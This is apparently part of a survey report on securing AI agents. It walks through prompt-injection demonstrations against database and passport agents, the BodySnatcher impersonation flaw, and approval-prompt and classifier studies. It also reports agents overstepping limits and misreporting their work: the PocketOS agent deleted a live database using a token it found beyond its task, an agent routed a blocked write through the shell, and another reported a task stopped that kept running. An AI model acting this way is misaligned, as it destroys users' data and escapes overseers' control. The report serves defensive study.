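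Docker's public library also offered the flawed server as a ready-made image. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Park reports that people had downloaded the image more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro's research group, TrendAI, reported the flaw to Docker on 28 January 2026, and Docker then removed the image.

The 100,000 figure is a count of downloads, and a single company's automated builds can download the same image hundreds of times. Park writes that the image ended up in "countless production deployments", but he doesn't name any deployments or victims. TrendAI also says the flaw had been public for more than a year before Docker removed the image. By Datadog's timeline, it had been public for about five months and was first reported privately fourteen months before the removal.

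Park calls attacks on such connections "return-to-tool". A planted instruction makes an agent use its approved tools against the person or company it works for. He compares this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together pieces of a program's existing code instead of adding new code. Only the name is new, since an invoice that gets an agent to change a supplier's bank details would already qualify. The more useful part of the work is the three demonstrations in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, all on systems the researchers built themselves.

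In the first, a support agent read customers' tickets through the flawed Postgres server. An attacker posing as an ordinary customer planted a ticket that got the agent to read a table of access keys, escape the read-only restriction and copy the keys into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could read them. The attack took two tool calls.

The second attack needed no software flaw, because the agent's login could already write to the database. The agent was supposed to give each new ticket a priority, but a planted ticket made it encrypt every customer's email address, using Postgres's own encryption functions and a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported only that. The company might find the passphrase in the database's log of recent changes, but a self-managed Postgres system with default settings can overwrite that log within hours.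 TrendAI wrote seven drafts of the ticket before the attack worked reliably, then reproduced it on six models from 2024 and 2025.

The third demonstration imitated a bank's identity checks. Customers uploaded images of their passports, software turned each image into text, and an agent copied the details into a database. Hidden text in one image led the agent to add other customers' passport details to the attacker's record, which the system then displayed to the attacker for confirmation. TrendAI tried 200 planted texts on each of 13 models but published no overall success rate. It reported only that most of the models' developers had at least one model that leaked data, fully or partly, at least once. The attack can therefore work on more than one model, but the published results give little idea of how often it does.

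Two of the three attacks relied on permissions that the agent's job didn't require. A support agent never needs to read access keys, and TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* accepts that denying it the table that holds them would have been the simpler control. The encryption attack depended on a login that could change customers' email addresses, which an agent that only sets priorities doesn't need to do. Park argues that controlling which tables a login can use won't stop these attacks, but that is true only of the passport agent, which needs the passport table for its job.

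A similar flaw appeared in Amazon's Postgres MCP server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a security bulletin from 9 September, warns that crafted text in content the agent processed might get past the server's read-only check and run operating-system commands on the machine hosting the database. This applied only if the customer managed that machine itself. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7. In a related bulletin, AWS (2026) calls a dedicated login with minimal privileges the "strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives.

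### The PocketOS deletion

The clearest real case of damage through an older interface involved no attacker. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026, the agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for bookings and payments. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service.

Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task, the agent encountered credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task.

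Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it covered everything in his account. He says Railway gave him no warning that the token could also delete live data. The agent sent one deletion request, which erased the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume. If that is accurate, the agent hallucinated the state of the system and also made a poor decision, because nobody had asked it to delete anything.

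Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, doesn't name PocketOS but confirms how the request got through. The request went to what Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint" (an endpoint is an address where an API accepts requests). This endpoint deleted volumes immediately and had no undo. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes software that delays deletions by default, so Railway had already built the safeguard but hadn't applied it to this endpoint.

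The endpoint was less obscure than the word "legacy" may suggest. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's API had always deleted immediately and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Immediate deletion is a reasonable design for a script, whose author decided in advance what it should delete, but a much worse one for an agent that chooses what to delete as it runs.

Railway also offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, which supports Crane's complaint. A narrower token might have stopped the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible.

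Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. An early press report in the AI Incident Database described months of customer data as lost. Railway then recovered the database, as Crane confirmed, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

The backups may never have been destroyed. Crane thought they were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable in the UI", and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at a separate site. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore anything without Railway's help.

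Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups too. The new delay has confused at least one customer, meirelon, who complained around August 2026 in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway reported successful deletions that never took effect. The volumes were waiting out the 48 hours but still appeared in the list, so the user kept repeating the command. An agent could easily draw the same false conclusion and try something more drastic. A delay works better if the system clearly labels the volume as awaiting deletion.

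### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage support tickets and staff requests. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to one of a fixed set of workflows, such as resetting a password. An API lets employees reach the chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it let outside programs contact them through the same API.

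AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, found two faults in how this connection identified people. First, ServiceNow had given every customer's system the same secret for authenticating outside programs, so anyone who learned it could contact the Virtual Agent of any company where the connection was active. Second, the system accepted an email address as proof of identity, without a password or a second check. A stranger who had the secret could therefore act as an administrator by supplying the administrator's address.

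AppOmni considers these faults fairly minor without the AI agents. A stranger could send a misleading message to a support worker under someone else's name, but couldn't see the reply. The AI agents made the faults much more serious because an agent accepts a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps. ServiceNow had supplied all customers of the AI product with an example agent that could create records in any table. The attack could reach any active agent, even one that hadn't been deployed to a chat channel.

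Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, used the example agent to create a user and give it an administrator's role. He then reset the password and logged in. The agent had asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see these requests, but he could predict when they would come, and he sent the approvals under the same false identity.

BodySnatcher was an authentication failure that let a stranger direct an agent. ServiceNow's system wrongly identified the stranger as an administrator, so the agent followed the stranger's instructions. This was not a prompt injection, because nobody planted text for the agent to read while it worked for someone else, and a model that ignored every planted instruction would still have obeyed the stranger.

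ServiceNow's AI agents were also vulnerable to prompt injection, a separate problem from BodySnatcher. About two months before BodySnatcher was disclosed, AppOmni showed that attackers could exploit the agents' default settings by planting instructions that caused one agent to recruit a more powerful one.

ServiceNow's account supports the main finding. In its description in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, ServiceNow says that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The description doesn't mention the example agent or Costello's route to an administrator's account, details that come from AppOmni.

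AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026), which found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, also lists exploitation as "none". AppOmni says ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far. It has a commercial reason to say so, though the access it demonstrated was about as broad as a stranger could get on that platform.

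### Desktop programs without an API

An agent can operate some old programs only through the screen. Most of the evidence here comes from general tests of computer-use agents, so the risks specific to old software are largely inferred from how the connection works.

Suppose the invoice agent needs to update a supplier's phone number. Through an API, it would send the supplier's ID and the new phone number, and the program could return the name of the supplier it had changed or a specific error, such as "record locked". Through the screen, the agent clicks and types, then gets back a screenshot.

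An agent that relies on screenshots may miss an error if an old program signals it with a beep, or with a message that vanishes before the next screenshot. If the form looks unchanged after the agent clicks "Save", the program may have ignored the click, may still be working, or may have saved the entry and displayed the same form again. An agent that wrongly assumes the save failed could enter an invoice twice.

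The agent also gets no independent confirmation that it has selected the right record. If another employee adds a supplier after the agent takes its screenshot, every row below the new one moves down, and the agent clicks the wrong company. The program accepts the click because that company is a valid choice. Similarly, in the test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent failed to switch chats and sent one employee's password to another.

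Screenshots also mix a document's contents with the program's controls. An API can return a supplier's notes in a field labelled "notes", which the program around the agent can remove or mark as untrusted. In a screenshot, the notes and the "Delete" button are both pixels, so an attacker who can add text to the notes could make that text look like a message from the accounting program. A security check outside the model may receive only the coordinates of a click, which don't show whether the click opens a record or deletes it.

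Some desktop programs provide descriptions of their buttons and fields for screen readers, software that reads a screen aloud to blind users. An agent can use those descriptions too, which restores some of the missing information. Old programs that draw their own controls often don't provide them, and even when a program does, they may not pass through a remote desktop connection.

The error rates in earlier sections are only a rough guide to the risk. Computer-use agents resisted injections somewhat better than tool-calling agents in Gray Swan's competition, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on a graphical interface than in a coding environment. None of those tests measured how often an agent picks the wrong supplier in a thirty-year-old accounting program.

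A company could measure this itself by having the agent enter invoices in a copy of the program and comparing the resulting records with the correct ones. It would need a large sample. Suppose the agent enters 500 invoices with no errors. The highest error rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05$$

which gives *p* of about 0.6%. A company that processes 40,000 invoices a year could therefore still have about 240 wrong entries, even after a perfect test.

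### Networks

Network engineers work from tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages, many of which contain text from people who have no authority over the network. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would change a network's configuration when the only approval was a claim in such text. For example, a ticket might say that a manager had approved the change, or that an emergency procedure had replaced the usual one. Genuine approvals were in a separate record that the attacker could not edit.

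The agent had six simulated tools, ranging from a log reader to one that changed the configuration, and chose one action in each scenario. Three small open models were each tested on 80 attack scenarios, for 240 runs in total. Without protection, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of runs. The rate was 67.5% when the attack text directly told the agent to ignore the rules or skip approval, and 97.5% when it made a more plausible claim, such as a false approval.

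The unprotected agents also made the right change in all ten scenarios with genuine approval, so they acted on plausible claims of approval almost as often as on genuine approval.

A warning in the prompt that the texts were untrusted reduced unsafe actions to 3.75% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 63.75% for Qwen2.5-7B. A second check by the same model, without the planted text in its input, lowered the average rate of unsafe actions across all three models to 10%.

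Banning configuration changes reduced unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked every approved change. The most effective protection was a fixed program that compared each proposed change with the approval record. It allowed the approved changes and stopped all 240 attacks. The test's design partly guaranteed this result, because none of the attacks had a matching approval and the researchers assumed that attackers couldn't alter the records.

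The 82.5% is a poor estimate of what a current commercial agent would do, since all three models are much less capable than the ones behind such agents and no real equipment was involved. The comparison between protections is more useful, because the program that checks approvals doesn't depend on how well the model resists the text.

### Industrial equipment

Many industrial controllers can't check whether a command was approved, or even who sent it. Modbus, a protocol from 1979, is still a common way to read and control equipment such as pumps and valves. A basic Modbus command contains a device number, a code for the operation, an address in the device's memory and, if the command changes something, a new value. It has no field for a user name, a password or a signature. The controller checks that the command is well formed and that the address exists, and then carries it out.

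The original Modbus protocol doesn't identify who sent a command. This was reasonable when the only other machine on the cable was the plant's own control computer. When a company runs Modbus over an ordinary network, however, any program that can reach the controller can send it commands. A newer version of the protocol uses certificates to identify the sender, but much of the older equipment can't use it.

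An agent on that network wouldn't need to find a password, as the PocketOS agent found a token. A planted instruction in a maintenance log could get it to send a valid command to a pump. Without an attacker, the agent might hallucinate a memory address and change the pump's speed when it meant to change a temperature limit. The protections that would have helped with the databases don't carry over well. A basic Modbus controller has no accounts to restrict, and an operator can't always undo the physical effect of a command. A program that checks approvals would help only if the agent had no other route to the controller, such as a shell command that sends a Modbus message directly. (A later section covers guidance for industrial operators.)

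The best-documented agent incidents involve developers' tools, office files and cloud services, and none reached an industrial controller. The danger to industrial equipment is therefore inferred from how the Modbus protocol works. The lack of a documented case isn't strong evidence that none has occurred, because a basic Modbus command identifies its sender by a network address at most. Investigators would need records from the network or the agent to find out whether an agent had sent it.

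## Does asking a person to approve each action help?

A basic industrial controller can't check whether anyone approved a command, but the program that runs an agent can show a person a proposed tool call and wait for a yes or no before carrying it out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running.

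There is a good case for asking the person who set the task to approve each action, because they know what they meant by it. If an agent proposes to delete invoices that someone only asked it to rename, that person can refuse, whether the agent is following a planted instruction or has hallucinated a duplicate. Approval is also more flexible than taking away the agent's permission to delete, because the person can still allow the deletions they want. Finally, approval comes before the damage, whereas an alert would have been little use to PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds.

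Many companies depend on human approval. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent acts outside its assigned job, 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action, and only 11% said they block it automatically.

All of this assumes that the person reads the prompt and that the prompt describes what will run.

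### What people do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence that users approve actions without checking them, since most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. The announcement also describes an experiment, which is better evidence.

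A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

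Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them. If the invoice-renaming job asked for approval of each of its 81 tool calls, it would pass 50 prompts with more than a third of the calls left. But fatigue can't explain all the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

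The testers risked nothing, and someone whose own database was at risk might look more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and a wrong supplier number would be much harder to spot. The experiment also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It did not test adaptive attacks on the classifier either.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and says business customers using the mode ship about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

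The closest thing to a controlled experiment is a browser game, open to anyone, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two in three threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably because players knew they were looking for threats, while the testers were trying to get coding done, as most people are when a real approval prompt appears.

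Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Including only flagged sessions could also skew the comparison. If the system flags auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode is no safer.

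Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI staff had let the company's coding agent run any command beginning with the word "python". A Python program can delete files or send data out, so a rule like that removes most of the protection the prompts provided.

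Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame design rather than users in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that products give users instructions to check an agent's work but almost no means of doing so, and that long use of automation wears down the skills they would need. The two-in-three score from the game fits this argument better than the idea that people can't recognise a dangerous command.

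### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces the person's approval. Edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. A classifier reviews all other actions, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its input leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

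If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the second omission prevents the classifier from checking whether the number came from a real query or the model made it up. Anthropic accepted this weakness in exchange for resistance to injection. In the invoice job, the classifier couldn't distinguish a payment to an invented supplier number from a payment to a real one.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted inside the company, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the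 project's history, and would realise this at once if they read the approval prompt.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, uses a separate agent to review actions that would go outside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent refused seven of the other 720. The coding agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user would be interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

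Auto mode has stopped attacks in some tests but not in others. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to catch. The attacks had also been tuned on an older model, not on auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave the classifier itself a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% at first, and 7% after Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it. Smith (2026), in *A Simple Website Summary Just Exposed the Limits of AI Coding Guardrails*, reports that a researcher later got code to run despite auto mode, which Anthropic describes as best-effort and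 not a security guarantee.

### When the prompt doesn't match the action

Even an attentive person can judge only what the screen shows, and many coding agents write the description that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) builds on a demonstration by the security firm Checkmarx that a hijacked agent can describe a harmless step while a different command runs. Hallucination can cause the same mismatch without deceit. If an agent misidentifies the database it is connected to as the test database, it will ask to reset the test database, and the user will unknowingly approve resetting a different one.

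Weng's remedy comes from banking and cryptocurrency hardware wallets, where a trusted device shows the customer the real transaction. A program outside the agent would intercept the command, work out what it does and show that to the user through a channel the agent can't write to or answer on. The user's approval would apply only to that exact command.

Working out what a command does is the hard part. When Weng's prototype can't interpret a command, it marks the command as uninspectable and asks the user about it. On 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0% through without a prompt. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, and asking about nearly everything brings back approval fatigue. A longer list of trusted programs would mean fewer prompts but more missed abuses, and Weng found no setting that avoids this trade-off. The prototype also only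 assumes the interception and the secure channel, and Weng didn't test whether people understand an accurate prompt.

A valid approval can also become outdated. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves payment of invoice 4711, and the company then blocks the supplier. The system the paper proposes would cancel the approval because the facts behind it had changed. It also lets each approval be used only once. *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that an agent could otherwise reuse an approval that names a tool or a session instead of the exact action.

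The approval also has to come from the right person. In the BodySnatcher attack, it came from the researcher posing as the administrator.

An approval prompt can be accurate even when the action is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file called report.csv to an auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the prompt doesn't show that a planted note in a supplier's document led the agent to build the file from raw records the user had said not to share. The paper proposes a screen that would compare the combined effect of the agent's steps with the user's original restrictions.

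The text of a command can hide its effects in the same way. A prompt showing the expected cleanup command would probably not have alarmed the developer who lost 48,218 files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes that a reviewer see a report of what a command did, and that the result be kept only if the reviewer allows it. The paper's reviewer is a model, but a person could use such a report too. The developer would probably have noticed a list of deleted files outside the test copy.

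### Fewer prompts, for steps nobody can undo

The main evidence in favor of approval is Cyera's estimate that requiring it for irreversible actions would cover most of the 65 deletions among its 344 company incidents. Some press coverage went further, including РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, which reports that Cyera estimated human confirmation would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Cyera makes that claim for five controls together, including spending limits and restricting an agent to its user's own permissions.

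Even the narrower claim is a security vendor's judgement, and how many deletions the prompts would have stopped depends on who was reading them. At the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, the prompts would have stopped about 9 of the 65 deletions, compared with about 43 at the rate of the game's players.

These findings are compatible. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones, whereas Cyera is describing a prompt that appears only before actions like deleting something or transferring money. Someone who sees one such prompt a week may well read it. Some indirect evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they do engage with some kinds of question. But they may reject a plan only because they want different code, so this doesn't prove that people notice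 danger.

Making prompts rare probably isn't enough, because the testers caught only about 17% even early on. The prompt would also need to make the danger obvious. A lecture at UT Austin recommends showing an action's targets, values, timing and preconditions, and warns that "approve deployment" is too vague. For PocketOS, the prompt might have included the volume's name, a note that the live system was using it, and a warning that its backups would be deleted too. No published experiment has measured how often people stop harmful actions when prompts are rare and specific, so the case for such prompts is reasonable but unproven. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

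Developers have several ways to make agents ask for approval less often. Some agents ask only when an action would leave the sandbox, and others ask for approval of a whole plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes fixed rules that sort actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do. The rules block the most dangerous actions, allow the low-risk ones, and leave the rest for a person to review.

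Sorting by reversibility works poorly on the old accounting program that saves every entry permanently. Entering each of forty invoices is irreversible there, so the clerk would face forty prompts in a row and the fatigue would return. Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, suggested a better arrangement to the Russian press. The agent collects the data and prepares a plan, a person approves it, and a separate program carries it out. For the invoices, the agent would write all forty entries to a list without touching the accounts. The clerk could then check the suppliers and amounts against the paper invoices in one sitting, before anything became permanent.

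## What limits can be enforced outside the model?

If a clerk approves a list of forty invoices, the program that enters them should enter only those forty, whatever the agent requests. Operating systems have enforced limits like this on ordinary programs for decades. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that agents took on most of an operating system's jobs within about three years but few of its protections. The core of an operating system runs at ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, while ordinary programs run at ring 3, a restricted level. An agent has no such division by default, so the clerk's request and a stranger's PDF can both lead to actions with the clerk's full authority.

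On this view, several attacks on agents are classical attacks on unprotected systems. Poisoning an agent's memory is tampering with stored data that has no integrity check, and a poisoned tool description works like a malicious device driver. Indirect prompt injection is an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

The researchers looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found a close equivalent for 11 and none for 65. The count of 65 is a poor measure of danger, because the researchers based most of their judgments on documentation and included mechanisms, such as a debugger, that matter little to prompt injection or hallucinated actions. The count also leaves out protections that the computer's own operating system can put around the agent.

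Their standard for judging a protection, which comes from a 1972 report by James Anderson, is more useful. Every request must pass through the protection, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify. A rule in the prompt fails on all three counts, and it may not stay in the prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which the summaries that replace older text in long sessions kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit could have been lost this way.

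A check outside the model can fail to cover every way an agent can act. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. When Li and colleagues gave the agent a task that called for such a write, the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Five runs with one model don't give a reliable rate, but they show that the limit applied only to the file tool.

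### Separate accounts and sandboxes

The Windows agent workspace limits the whole agent by running it in a separate session under its own account. The session has its own desktop, clipboard and input devices, so the agent can't read what the worker has copied or type into the worker's open windows.

The agent's account starts with little access to the worker's personal files. With consent, Microsoft gives it read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Each agent has its own settings page, where the worker can always allow access, decide each time, or refuse it. These choices apply to all six folders together, so a worker can't use them to share invoices in Documents without also sharing family photographs in Pictures. The worker could instead refuse access to all six and share a separate folder with the agent's account.

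A planted instruction or a hallucinated duplicate can still lead the agent to delete or overwrite anything in the six folders. The agent can also open programs installed for all users and read folders that every account on the machine can read. It can't use the worker's administrator rights, so it shouldn't be able to damage the system itself.

Microsoft showed a newer version of Copilot in October 2026, with separate switches for reading files, taking actions and using AI models on the device. Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026) describes the demonstration, in which the agent found tax documents for an accountant, renamed and compressed them, and drafted an email. It stopped for approval before sending the email, which protects against a leak, but it had already renamed the files by then.

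Microsoft Execution Containers let developers set tighter limits than the six folders. It is difficult to decide in advance what an agent needs, so the containers have three modes, which Clubic describes. Enforcement blocks anything outside the rules, Learning blocks it and logs the attempt, and Permissive allows it and logs it. A developer who permits everything in the log could create a rule that allows an agent's mistake, so somebody has to read the log first. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that the October release didn't include the controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's, or the central management of these policies.

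It is less certain how firmly these containers hold. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a reference note on the tool, quotes Microsoft's preview documentation: "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft removed that warning on 6 October 2026, just before general release. It is also developing small virtual machines, or "micro-VMs", for riskier work, because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Micro-VMs use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the computer, but they are still experimental.

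Even a perfect sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the access its job requires. A practitioner at the security company Sophos notes in SC Media that an agent with a password and internet access can send the password to an attacker from inside the sandbox. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process could read the passwords and access keys in another process's settings if both ran under the same account. When the researchers asked them to read such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five.

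The remedy is for a separate program to hold the password, make the connection and return only the result. But if the agent can still choose the address, it can have that program send the password to an attacker's server. The Sophos practitioner therefore recommends tools that fix the address and the operation in advance and leave the agent only a few values to fill in.

Administrators also need a way to stop an agent from outside the model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code could report that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running. An administrator who shuts down the whole container doesn't have to rely on that report.

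### Checking each call

Suppose a support agent has a refund tool that takes an order number, an amount and a destination account. A customer's message contains a planted account number, and the model requests an $80 refund to that account. If the program around the model checks only that the refund tool exists, the amount is a number and the account number has the right form, it will send the money to the attacker.

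In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes controlling which tools an agent has from per-call authorisation, which checks whether this user may make this call with these values now. In June 2026 he examined the public code of three frameworks for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three controlled which tools the agent could call, but by default none checked the values against a policy that could block the call. Developers could add such a check, and Stripe's servers may do checks that the public code doesn't show.

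In August, *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reported a similar result for LangGraph and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. Dantuluri and Sundi sell a product that fills the gap, and Mellafe Zuvic offers a free one, but anyone can check the finding because the code is public. The gap isn't exactly a defect, since none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, but it is dangerous for a developer to assume that one is.

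Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate shows what a per-call check involves. Before a tool runs, it applies five rules:

1. The tool must be on the company's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. A payment must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. An action that changes something must carry a one-time key where the policy requires one, so that a repeat can't slip through.
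5. Anything that fails a check or causes an error gets a refusal.

In a simulated shop, LangChain's default code carried out a request to change a merchant's payout account, while ScopeGate refused the same request. ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attempts to get around it and 29 more from a model that learned from its refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These were small tests by the tool's own author, but they did reveal a bug. An early version refused amounts greater than the ceiling but accepted "not a number", a special value that computers don't treat as greater than anything.

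The approved list has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. If the agent could add accounts to the list after reading a customer's message, an attacker could plant text in the message telling the agent to add an account and then pay it.

Per-call checks protect against some hallucinations as well. An invented account fails the second rule. An invented amount passes if it is below the ceiling, so an agent could refund $80 for an $18 order unless the policy also compares the amount with the order. A ceiling on each refund also leaves the total open. If the ceiling is *c* and the agent can make *n* refunds before anyone notices, the most it can lose is

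$$L_{\max}=\min(n\,c,\;B)$$

where *B* is a limit on total refunds over the same period. With a $200 ceiling and 300 refunds a day, an agent could pay out $60,000 in a day without breaking the rule for any single refund. A daily limit of $5,000 would cap the loss at that amount, though it would also stop genuine refunds on a busy day.

Some agents pass parts of a job to subagents. In tests by Li and colleagues, subagents could write outside the project folder whenever their parent could. Dantuluri and Sundi give each subagent a signed permit that can only narrow the parent's authority. In their simulation, a hijacked subagent with an ordinary shared credential could reach all 8,100 possible actions, while one with a narrowed permit could reach 1.5 on average. The lower figure follows almost directly from the design, because the simulated jobs needed only one or two actions each. A subagent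 doing a real job that needs broad access would still have it.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

An approval can become outdated before the agent uses it. For example, a company may block a supplier after someone has approved its invoice. An agent that still treats the approval as valid is mistaken, even though it didn't invent the approval.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposed in July that the service making a change should recheck authority in the same indivisible step as the change. He calls this commit-time authorisation. The check passes only if there is a live approval for exactly this action, the facts behind the approval still hold, any earlier steps the action depends on are complete, and nobody has cancelled the branch of work that the request comes from.

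All of these conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund when the order record says the item arrived broken. The record then changes to show a replacement, and the manager approves again as a goodwill gesture but later withdraws the second approval. A careless program could find that one approval is live and that another matches the current record, and pay. Yet no live approval covers the order as it now stands. In symbols, with *J* for an approval and *s* for a condition, the correct rule and the careless one differ only in the order of two terms:

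$$\exists J\;\forall s:\ s \text{ holds for } J \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall s\;\exists J:\ s \text{ holds for } J$$

This problem has occurred in practice. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, for example after a script was rewritten.

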